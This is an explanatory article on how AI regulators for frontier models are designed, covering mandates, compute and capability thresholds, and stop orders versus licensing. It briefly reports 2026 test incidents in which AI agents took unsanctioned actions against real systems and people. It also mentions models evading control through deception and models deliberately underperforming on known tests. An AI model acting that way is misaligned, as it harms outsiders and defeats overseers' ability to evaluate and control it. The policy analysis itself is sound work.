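# Regulators for high-risk AI: how their design and timing affect risk

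## What an AI regulator does, and which bodies exist now

An AI regulator is a public body that sets or enforces rules on how companies build, test, release and use artificial intelligence. Governments began setting up specialised offices for the most capable systems in 2023. By December 2026, the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China each had at least one public body responsible for such systems, and California and New York had passed their own laws. Some of these bodies can fine a company, while others can only ask to see its models.

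They worry most about high-risk AI, meaning AI able to cause severe harm to many people. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, one with catastrophic hacking ability, and one that evades human control through deception. The systems closest to such abilities are frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. A company that trains them is a frontier developer. In European law, "high-risk" has a narrower meaning. It covers particular uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. General-purpose models fall under separate rules in the same law.

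### Why private incentives can leave too much risk

A company that builds a dangerous product exposes other people to some of the danger. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached the systems of other companies, as Rozen reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The owners of those systems had no say in how the two developers trained or ran the tools. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and it can affect whole countries. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a small number of developers, mostly in the United States and China, make the most important decisions, while the risks are global.

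Suppose a developer can cut the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending $2 billion on testing and security, and that the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage to other people. The spending prevents an expected loss of $10 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But a company with $100 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so its own expected saving is only $1 billion. If it considered only its finances, it would not spend the $2 billion. In general, if care at level x costs c(x) and leaves a probability p(x) of harm H, society does best by minimising c(x) + p(x)H. A company with assets A minimises c(x) + p(x)min(H, A), even under a legal system that makes it pay for everything it can. Whenever H is larger than A, the company takes too little care. Real developers also care about their reputation, keeping customers and staff, and acting on their conscience.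 These concerns reduce the shortfall in care, but nobody has measured by how much.

Competition, however, discourages developers from delaying a release for extra tests. Suppose two developers could each hold back a new model for a month of testing. Both may prefer both waiting to neither waiting, but a developer that waits alone loses customers to the other. Each therefore has a reason to release without waiting, regardless of what it expects the other to do. A rule that binds both solves this problem between them, but it does nothing about a third developer beyond its reach, who may be close behind. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models.

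Outsiders also know less than developers. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, but they have no practical way to tell whether it would help someone breed a pathogen, so they cannot reward the company that took more care to prevent that. Sometimes the developer does not know either, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected. Anderljung and colleagues based their case for regulation on this problem and two related ones: developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and capabilities spread quickly to others, who may drop the safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the contributors, which makes that conclusion harder to dismiss as hostility to the industry, though large companies can also gain from rules that burden smaller ones.

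The 2023 paper was mostly a forecast. Its contributors thought that the models then in use did not yet have capabilities that posed severe risks to public safety. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of actual incidents in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These events fall far short of catastrophe, but they show that a model can harm outsiders when its developer has only begun to examine it.

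### What courts can do

The lawsuit is an older remedy for harm to outsiders, and it has several strengths. Courts look at harm that has already happened, so no official has to foresee the danger. The prospect of paying damages gives every company a reason to be careful, including those that no inspector visits. Claimants can often demand internal documents, which brings out facts that a developer would rather keep private. Liability may provide most of the protection needed against moderate harms traceable to one model, such as a breached database.

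It does much worse with disasters. Damages cannot exceed what the company and its insurers can pay, which is the A in the formula above. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes judgment-proof. Governments can require insurance, as many do for nuclear plants, but insurers also limit what they will cover, and they have no history of AI catastrophes to use in setting premiums. It can also be hard to prove which developer caused the harm, for example if an attacker used three models and a textbook. Nor can money compensate people who have died. A court can sometimes forbid dangerous conduct in advance, but only if somebody already knows of the danger and can prove it to a judge.

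The case for a regulator is strongest when the harm would be too large to compensate and outsiders cannot see it coming. Even then, a regulator can make things worse. Approval based on weak tests may reassure customers who would otherwise have been careful, and a costly rule may push development towards companies or countries that take less care. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly.

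### The five steps of regulatory work

A regulator sets a standard, learns the facts, judges them, acts, and revises. The danger that a chatbot might help an amateur make a chemical weapon can illustrate each step.

The standard has to define how much help is too much and what safeguards a developer must have. This is hard because the same reaction can produce a medicine or a poison.

Someone has to test a particular model to learn the facts about it. In October 2026, Scale AI, which builds tests for AI systems, published one in partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly; the best answered about 67 percent correctly. The models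 often identified that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. Scale keeps the questions out of circulation because models learn widely distributed tests and then score well on them without being better at the underlying task.

An official still has to decide whether a model that scores 67 percent is safe enough. That means comparing the score with the standard, allowing for the test's errors, estimating how much an amateur could have found in a library, and weighing the danger against how useful the same answers are to honest chemists. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that this analysis and the policy decision are the government's responsibility.

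The regulator can then act in many ways. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range from unrestricted release, through release with extra safeguards, to no release. The strongest action is a stop order, an official order to halt or withdraw a model. The mildest is a request for changes, which may work well when the company agrees with the finding.

Rules need to be revised because the facts behind them change. Users discover new ways around safeguards, developers attach new tools to old models, and a test that separated safe models from dangerous ones last year may no longer do so. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant new information appears. The rules also need to be reassessed when that happens.

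Their scheme has three building blocks: standards, visibility into what developers do, and compliance. Judgement and revision should be separate steps because a regulator with excellent tests and strong powers can still misread a result or keep enforcing a rule that no longer fits. If each of the first four steps succeeds nine times in ten, and their failures are independent, the regulator catches about two dangerous models in three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). These numbers are made up, but because the probabilities multiply, a large improvement at one step may achieve little while another stays weak.

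### Regulators, institutes, panels and task forces

Strictly speaking, an AI regulator has legal power to make a company do something, though news reports often use the term for any public body with AI in its name. A regulator may carry out all five steps itself or rely on others for some of them.

A testing institute examines models and tells the developer, and perhaps the government, what it found. The developer may ignore the findings unless another body can act on them. A standards body writes down good practice. For example, in November 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives a user beyond what the user already knows. Standards documents like this aren't binding until a law, a contract or a regulator refers to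 them.

Advisory panels offer judgement but cannot make decisions. The EU AI Act, for example, provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert officials to a dangerous model. A task force brings together officials from several agencies for a limited period, usually to produce a plan. Its members may have considerable powers in their own agencies, but the task force itself rarely has any.

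Schwab and colleagues read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer, and found that almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on its results. Only 22 percent of the provisions they recorded were in binding law, and outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. Because they studied texts, their findings don't show how much influence these bodies have in practice. For example, a developer may fix a fault simply because a respected tester found it.

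### The main bodies in December 2026

| Body | Legal basis | Binding powers | Created |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Commission decision; EU AI Act | Yes, over general-purpose models | 2024 |
| CAISI (now officially CAISSI), US | Commerce Department decision, within NIST | None | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), US | Presidential announcement and charter | None of its own | 2026 |
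| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, within the science and technology department | None | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute |
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Senate Bill 53 of 2025 | The office receives incident reports; the attorney general can seek penalties | Both predate the law, which took effect in 2026 |
| New York: office within the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act of 2025 | Disclosure duties from 2027; the attorney general can seek penalties | Under the 2025 act, as amended |
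| Cyberspace Administration of China | Cybersecurity and data laws; 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes, including security assessments before some public launches | 2014 |

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, comes closest to being a dedicated regulator of frontier models. It shares responsibility for the wider law with national authorities, and Prabhakar and colleagues note that the system depends on these bodies' coordination and capacity, and on the completion of technical standards. China's Cyberspace Administration is an internet regulator whose remit grew to include AI, so control of online content shapes much of what it does.

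The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and many of its binding rules come from state law. California's law, for example, sets duties concerning models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and the catastrophic risks they pose. At the federal level, the technical work falls largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and contributes to standards. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what a model is capable of. This access is unusually deep, and all of it depends on voluntary agreements.

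In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The term "super intelligence" comes from an executive order of 29 September. *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA page (Friesen, 2024; updated November 2026), cites the order as the reason for new wording in the agency's communications. In these titles the government uses the term to mean AI, whether or not a system surpasses human ability.

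The SI Force has more political weight but, so far, less institutional structure. President Trump announced it on 4 October 2026, and its members include the vice president and the defense and Treasury secretaries (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the task force would commission a study of AI risk from the President's science advisers and build a system for developers to report incidents. Its leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". Members discussed no new laws or rules at the same meeting, so the warning depends on political pressure and whatever powers their agencies already have.

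The United Kingdom has a well-regarded testing institute and leaves enforcement to sector regulators, such as those for finance and medicine. This works when a sector regulator can see the problem, but less well when the danger lies in the model itself and doesn't appear in any single use.

### Why evidence from other industries matters, and where AI differs

None of these arrangements has a long enough record to show how it affects the rate of serious harm. The AI Office gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Catastrophes are rare, so even a decade without one would be weak evidence that a regulator had prevented any. Counting a regulator's powers or published rules doesn't measure its effect on harm either. Prabhakar and colleagues, who score national policies as written, say that their method does not estimate enforcement success.

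The main questions about any design choice are how it changes the chance or size of harm, and how good the evidence is for that mechanism. A stop order can reduce a harm already under way, but only if officials learn of the harm in time and the company can still withdraw the model. Each of these steps has counterparts in medicine, aviation, finance, nuclear power and factory inspection, where there are decades of accidents and reforms to study and researchers have sometimes run proper experiments. How far a finding applies to AI depends on what caused it. If auditors go easy on companies because those companies pay them, AI auditors paid the same way would probably do so too. The right length for a drug trial is of little use to an AI regulator, because it depends on how bodies respond to drugs.

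Speed is the most obvious difference. An aircraft design stays in service for decades, while the most capable AI model may be surpassed within months. Prabhakar and colleagues observe that traditional rulemaking and procurement often move more slowly than the technology. Lessons about careful, lengthy approval therefore deserve less weight for AI than for other industries, and lessons about how an agency updates its rules deserve more.

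AI is also general: a drug regulator can check whether a pill treats a disease, but one AI model may write software, tutor children and plan chemical syntheses. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model's capabilities take shape in training and that every product built on it inherits them. Regulating a single product may therefore miss the danger, but a regulator that oversees the model cannot list all its uses in advance.

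The White House signed its 2026 accord on AI with six frontier developers (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). With so few companies to oversee, an AI regulator could know each one closely. But it would have almost no statistics to learn from, whereas a factory inspectorate can learn from averages across thousands of sites. Each company is also important enough to push back hard against the regulator.

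Expertise is scarce for a related reason. The people who best understand how to test a frontier model often work for the companies that train them, and those companies can outbid a government for the rest. Nuclear and financial regulators have the same problem, but it is worse in AI because knowledge of models goes out of date so quickly, and someone who leaves an AI company to become an inspector begins to fall behind.

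## Mandate: what the regulator is told to achieve and whom it covers

A regulator's mandate consists of the goals lawmakers set for it and the companies the law covers. The mandate determines what the regulator's experts work on, however good they are. If a second goal competes with safety, officials may neglect safety without meaning to. A gap in coverage can leave no one responsible for a dangerous model.

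### How a second goal draws effort away from safety

In economics, a principal delegates work to an agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, some of which the principal can measure much better than others. In one of their examples, a school that pays a bonus for test scores gives teachers reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

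The simplest version has two tasks. The agent puts effort t₁ into one and t₂ into the other, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. The principal observes each effort with some random error and pays a fixed sum, plus α₁ for each measured unit of task 1 and α₂ for each measured unit of task 2. The agent then chooses the efforts that maximise

α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so when α₁ is larger than α₂, the agent gains from every hour moved from task 2 to task 1 and spends none on task 2.

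Raising α₂ solves this problem only if the principal can measure task 2 reasonably well. Otherwise the agent's pay depends too much on luck, and a cautious agent wants compensation for that. If the measurement errors are independent, the compensation is ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂²), where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the errors. When σ₂² is very large, any substantial bonus for task 2 costs too much. The principal may then do best to drop the bonus for task 1 as well and pay a flat wage, because people do some work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derived a rule for designing jobs, which is to give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another.

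Regulators earn no commission on licences, but politicians can still reward and punish them. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009), which applies this theory to US federal agencies, lists hostile hearings, budget cuts, the loss of duties and the removal of appointees. Politicians can also see the results of promoting an industry within a year or two, in licences issued and money raised, but they can't see the accidents that good safety work prevents. Suppose that diligent inspection halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. A diligent agency then has a 95 percent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and a negligent one has a 90 percent chance, so both will probably have spotless records.

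Biber argues that agencies will neglect such goals even if their officials sincerely want what Congress wants and no company influences them. This applies only when the goals conflict. Fixing a security hole in an AI model protects the public and also makes the model easier to sell to a bank, so a body that promotes AI has no reason to skip the fix. But the goals do conflict when a test would delay a release.

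### Three agencies that promoted and policed

From 1954, Congress expected the US Atomic Energy Commission both to help build a private nuclear power industry and to license its plants. The division that developed reactors also controlled the money for safety research, and it favoured a new design, the breeder reactor, over studies of emergency cooling in the plants that utilities were already building. In hearings in the early 1970s, some of the commission's own experts doubted that the emergency cooling would work as promised. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and development to another agency.

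But in 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted, and the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NRC still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The NRC had inherited its predecessor's regulatory staff, and probably many of their habits too.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a weaker test. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board, Congress rewrote the agency's goals to put safety first and cut back its duty to promote aviation. This weakened the dual mandate but did not end it, as people often say it did. Biber quotes the federal code from 2000, which still required the administrator to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" along with the safety of air commerce. US airline deaths fell over the following decades, but so many other things improved, including cockpit equipment,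 training and the sharing of data on near misses, that nobody can credit the new wording with much of the fall. The new wording also did not stop the FAA from approving the Boeing 737 MAX, for which it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing.

Researchers have examined the Minerals Management Service more closely than any other case, and it fits the simple story least well. From 1982 it leased offshore oil and gas tracts, collected the government's revenue from them and regulated the drilling. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico. Within a month the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, decided to break up the agency, blaming its "three distinct and conflicting missions", as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) recounts.

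In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), a dissertation that later became a book, Carrigan doubted that diagnosis. The staff who collected revenue worked in a different place from the offshore regulators, with different skills and largely separate computer systems. If the agency had sacrificed safety to revenue, its revenue work should have gone well. But Congress directed most of its criticism at revenue collection, while the offshore division won awards and general political approval until 2010.

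Critics had also pointed out that the agency could keep part of the rent oil companies paid. But that money came from leases not yet producing, so approving more drilling would, if anything, have reduced it. Congress also fixed the amount in advance.

Leasing and safety regulation were much closer together, in a single division, and Carrigan accepts that their goals could have collided there. Congress and the Interior Department chose this arrangement because the two agencies that shared the work before 1982 had duplicated some tasks and overlooked others. Carrigan attributes the division's lean towards development mainly to politics, since presidents, Congress and the public all pushed for more drilling. A separate safety agency would have answered to the same president, so it could have faced some of the same pressure.

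Offshore spills were at historically low levels until the agency's final year as regulator. Carrigan warns that such a record may only mean that a rare disaster has not happened yet.

Carrigan also compared 144 US federal agencies, using scores that the White House budget office gave to their programmes under George W. Bush. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9 for meeting their goals, compared with 56.9 for the other 106. The gap stayed at about 9.5 points after Carrigan controlled for funding and for differences between departments. So combining goals seems to go with worse results.

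The details fit the multitask model less well. If agencies neglect regulation in favour of their other work, the other work should score higher. But in the combined agencies, regulatory programmes scored 49.0 and the rest 48.2, which looks more like general confusion than one goal displacing another. The scores are a rough measure, however, because they come from a single administration, were much higher for agencies with conservative leanings, and measured whether programmes met their stated goals, not accidents.

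Biber and Carrigan disagree less than their titles suggest. Biber explains which goal an agency tends to neglect, and Carrigan asks whether splitting the agency solves the problem. Biber, too, considers splitting often impractical because the goals are so entangled, and describes alternatives. Congress can make the hard trade-offs itself, though it has little time for them. It can order an agency to find better ways to measure the neglected goal, though staff may resist. Or it can let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, or even block them, but this leads to delay and lawsuits.

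Separating regulation from promotion probably helps most when the two jobs rely on little of the same information and the pressure to promote comes from the agency's own budget and staff. It helps much less when the pressure comes from the president.

### When safety is the only goal

Critics of the NRC accuse it of the opposite fault: with no duty except safety, it stifled nuclear power. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the NRC's first years. No reactor ordered after its creation began operating until 2023, when one at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up years late and at more than double the expected cost. The critics say regulators kept adding requirements during construction, so builders had to redo finished work while interest accumulated on the loans. Meanwhile the country burned more coal, which kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does.

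People still dispute how much of this the NRC caused. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil shock, and high interest rates hurt any project that takes a decade to build. Vogtle's troubles were due in large part to an unfinished design and the bankruptcy of its main contractor. The multitask model explains why the charge against the NRC is still plausible. An official will face a hearing if a reactor they approved melts down, but not if people die from coal smoke because a reactor opened late. Removing promotion from the mandate does not reduce the harm from delay, but it leaves no official with a duty to count it.

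In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement. The commission must now regulate efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The word "unnecessarily" means that the NRC doesn't have to promote reactors, but it does need a safety reason to hold one up. Opponents feared a drift back towards the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It will take many years to find out whether the change affects accidents, because serious accidents are so rare that even ten years without one is only weak evidence of safety.

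An AI regulator could make the same mistake, and that could itself reduce safety. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers, but it can also help a hospital or a small bank fix its systems first. Delaying its release by six months keeps it from attackers and defenders alike.

Most existing bodies have the older problem of mixed goals. CAISI sits in the Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, and the government has dropped the word "safety" from the centre's original name. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the EU AI Act as aiming both to protect safety and fundamental rights and to support innovation. A testing body does benefit somewhat from being close to the industry, because it needs staff who understand the models and early access to them.

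The nuclear and offshore cases suggest that a regulator's mandate should rank its goals, with safety first. They also suggest requiring the regulator to publish an estimate of the losses its delays cause, and having a different department promote the industry, with the freedom to object in public. A ranked mandate still leaves some decisions to judgment. Congress has told the National Park Service to put conservation ahead of tourism, for example, but rangers still have to decide how many car parks to allow.

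### What each kind of coverage catches

Lawmakers also need to decide what the mandate covers. They can set its scope by the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, which company made it, or what people use it for.

A compute threshold covers a model if training it took more than a set number of calculations. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. California set its threshold at 10²⁶. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁵, calculations, which is well over the EU threshold and just under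 California's.

Compute thresholds are attractive mostly for practical reasons. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before they start training, officials can check the figure, and the rule doesn't affect small companies, which cannot afford training on that scale. Toner and Fist, summing up a series of early workshops on frontier regulation, thought these were good reasons to use compute in a legal definition but doubted that it would be enough on its own. They expected developers to find creative ways of counting it. Similarly, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so many customers split large sums into smaller ones.

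Changes in how companies build AI have since become a bigger problem than creative counting of compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that these thresholds were set when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Reasoning models get much of their ability in other ways, including by computing for longer on each question, which a training-compute threshold doesn't count. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, adds that training after the main run, even with little compute, can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold.

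The European Commission has tried to close part of this gap. Its 2025 guidelines count the computing power used in later training. Under them, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the modified model's provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is another 10²⁵ calculations. Someone who removes the safeguards from a freely downloadable model might use less than a thousandth of that.

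Defining coverage by capability targets the danger directly. For example, a rule might cover any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended software, however its developer trained it. But someone has to test a model to learn whether the rule applies, so the developer cannot be sure beforehand, and a weak test can miss the ability.

A model's abilities may not even be stable. In Ferren and Nguyen's *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Nguyen notes that a model which looks unremarkable in isolation may become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software and real systems. Nguyen adds that too narrow a definition lets dangerous models out untested, while too broad a definition leaves the few people able to test models without enough time. De Mooy would extend coverage to whole systems of cooperating agents, which current laws mostly ignore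 because they attach duties to one model at a time.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed regulating large AI developers themselves, rather than particular models or uses. The rule might cover any company whose annual spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. The regulator could then examine everything the company does that affects risk, such as its security against theft, its experiments and its plans for the next model. The company also couldn't avoid regulation by training a model just below a compute threshold.

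This is the most natural way to reach internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company. Laws that apply when a product goes on the market can miss it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models as applying to providers that place such models on the EU market, so the rules may not cover a model used only inside the company. Yet the capability tests of 2026, in which agents attacked real outside systems, showed that a model can cause harm before it is released. California's law addresses internal use directly by requiring the largest developers to send the state summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risk it poses. The law identifies those developers by revenue (more than $500 million a year) as well as by compute.

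The weakness of company-based coverage is that it can miss small companies. If a dangerous model becomes cheap to build or adapt, its maker may fall below any spending threshold. Caputo expected that a move away from pretraining would let many more companies produce frontier models. A regulator that covered only five or six large companies would then oversee a shrinking share of the danger.

Coverage by use is the oldest approach and works well where the harm depends on the setting. An error that hardly matters in a film recommendation might kill someone in a medical device. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that supporters also like the freedom this approach leaves to developers. The EU AI Act defines high-risk systems by use, as either safety components of regulated products or systems meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice.

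Gardhouse and colleagues found that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, fit this scheme badly. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office shop. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who pushed, and offered to deliver goods in person. Running a shop isn't on the European list of high-risk uses. An agent could do bookkeeping and screen job applicants, but only the screening would count as high-risk. Criminals also don't declare their intended use. In June 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, depending on the type.

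The gaps are easier to see in particular cases, all of them hypothetical:

| Case | Compute | Capability | Company | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer uses a new frontier model only in-house | Covered, if duties start at training | Covered, if someone tests it that early | Covered | Usually missed |
| A start-up adapts a small free model for hacking | Missed | Covered, if officials know of it | Missed | Usually missed |
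| A mid-sized model becomes dangerous when users add new tools | Missed | Covered, if someone tests it again | Depends on who made it | Covered only for listed uses |
| A large developer trains a huge model that can do little harm | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Depends on the use |

Every entry in the capability column is correct, but three of the four depend on someone running a good test at the right time. The compute and company columns contain mistakes, but officials can fill them in from an electricity bill or a set of accounts. This is why LawAI, a legal research institute, recommended compute as a first filter, followed by capability tests. Adding a company-based rule would cover the in-house models. The start-up in the second row is hard to cover under any of these rules, and the remedy may have to come from the police or whoever released the original model.

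### Who may move the line

Any computing threshold in a law will go out of date, but whether it becomes too high or too low depends on which models the regulator wants to cover. Suppose that the computing power needed for some dangerous ability falls to a third each year, while the largest training runs grow fourfold. If a leading model with that ability takes 10²⁶ calculations to train now, then in two years a model could match it with about 10²⁵, and the leading developers would be using 1.6 × 10²⁷. A regulator that began with a threshold of 10²⁶ would then have to raise it sixteenfold to cover only the leaders, or lower it ninefold to cover every model with the dangerous ability.

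Toner and Fist noticed this ambiguity in the word "frontier", which can mean the most advanced models of the day or all models above some level of risk. They preferred the first meaning for a regulator whose main job is to learn what is coming. The second seems better for a regulator that has to prevent a particular harm, such as help with a biological weapon, because the harm is just as great when the model that enables it is two years old. LawAI suggests that lawmakers write the purpose of a threshold into the law, schedule regular reviews, and name a body with enough information and expertise to update the threshold.

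The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states object, and Caputo notes that the law obliges it to keep the criteria in line with the technology. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The European approach is faster, but it also lets officials who may be under pressure from the industry quietly exempt a company by raising a threshold that few voters have heard of.

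### A classified test

The United States has gone furthest in leaving the decision to officials. Since June 2026, an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has had the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems are "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring advanced cyber capabilities. The director must consult several other officials but can change the threshold without a vote in Congress, so the threshold can keep up with advances in the models.

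Some secrecy makes sense, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. But a developer that doesn't know the threshold cannot plan around it, or tell whether slightly less hacking skill would have kept its model below it. Developers may ask whether a model in progress qualifies. However, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that they cannot opt out of the assessment and that the government need not tell them the result. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, because the White House had not published it.

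A secret threshold would also make favouritism very hard for outsiders to detect. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier piece by Conner for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, imagines a president who holds back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family has invested. De Mooy proposes a compromise from export control. For decades, the US government published the encryption key length that triggered a review but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise announce which kinds of ability bring a model under review and keep the test questions secret.

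Choosing the NSA also raises the problem of mixed goals again. The agency breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones, so it might want to use a model that is unusually good at hacking while also having to assess the danger that model poses. The two jobs draw on much of the same knowledge, and Carrigan thought people overlook this kind of advantage when they break agencies up. Still, nobody outside the government can see how the director weighs the two jobs against each other.

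The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen could fall below the threshold if it was mediocre at hacking.

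## Powers over release: approval, stop orders and voluntary review

Once the NSA or any other body decides that its rules cover a model, it still needs some influence over whether the developer releases the model. Lawmakers can grant powers ranging from testing a model only if its developer agrees to requiring official approval before any model is released.

### Who has to prove what

Under voluntary review, a developer gives officials early access but can ignore what they find, and neither side has to prove anything. The UK AI Security Institute works this way, and its influence depends on developers wanting its advice or fearing embarrassment if they ignore it.

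A notification rule requires the developer to tell the government about a model, sometimes a fixed period before release. Similarly, under American merger law, companies planning a large merger must report it and usually wait 30 days. They can then go ahead unless the government persuades a court to stop them. The government bears the burden of proof, but it gets documents and some time to prepare its case.

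If officials can only issue stop orders, a company can release a product without approval, and the government has to find grounds to halt it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated dietary supplements roughly this way since 1994. By the mid-1990s, it had reports of heart attacks and strokes among people taking ephedra, a herbal stimulant sold for weight loss. It banned ephedra supplements in 2004, after linking them to about 155 deaths.

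Under licensing, a company must show that its product meets the standard before putting it on the market. The FDA regulates new medicines this way.

Licensing and stop orders would block the same products if everyone had a perfect test. When the evidence is thin, the burden of proof matters, because licensing keeps the product off the market while a stop-order system lets it through. The United States has tried both approaches with new industrial chemicals. From 1976, a manufacturer gave the Environmental Protection Agency 90 days' notice and could start production if the agency didn't object. The agency needed some evidence of danger before it could demand safety tests, and it often lacked that evidence because nobody had done the tests. In 2016 Congress required the agency to reach a finding on every new chemical before production could begin. New chemicals could no longer enter production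 by default, but the change also caused delays, and Congress's auditors found in 2023 that the agency seldom finished its reviews within the 90 days.

Stop orders also cannot recall an AI model once its developer has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because people around the world will have copies. If the developer runs the model only on its own servers, it can cut off access within minutes. The case for acting before release is therefore much stronger for downloadable models.

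### How sure an official should be

An invented example shows how the costs of the two possible errors should affect the decision. Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 10 to society and releasing a dangerous one leads to a disaster that costs 990. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release is right when

10(1 − p) > 990p, which means p < 10/(10 + 990) = 1 percent.

So an official should block a model that is 98 percent likely to be safe. Suppose also that 2 percent of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of those but raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models:

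| | Dangerous | Safe | Chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 40 | 8,820 | about 0.45% |
| Fail the test | 160 | 980 | about 14% |

The best policy is to release the models that pass and hold back the rest. This gains society an average of 4.86 per model across all 10,000 models. Releasing everything would lose 10 per model, and releasing nothing would gain zero.

The legal standard of proof could easily undo this result. If a law allowed a stop order only when danger was more likely than not, officials could not stop even the models that failed, because each is still 86 percent likely to be safe. Yet releasing one causes society an average loss of about 130. That standard is sensible in an ordinary lawsuit, where the two possible errors do similar damage, but it is far too demanding when one error does 99 times as much damage as the other.

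Officials also consider their own careers. An official might expect five times as much blame for a disaster as the harm to society would justify, but only proportionate blame for holding back a good model. That official would approve a model only if the chance that it is dangerous were below 10/(10 + 4,950), or about 0.2 percent. Models that pass the test have a 0.45 percent chance of being dangerous, so the official would refuse them all and society would lose the whole 4.86.

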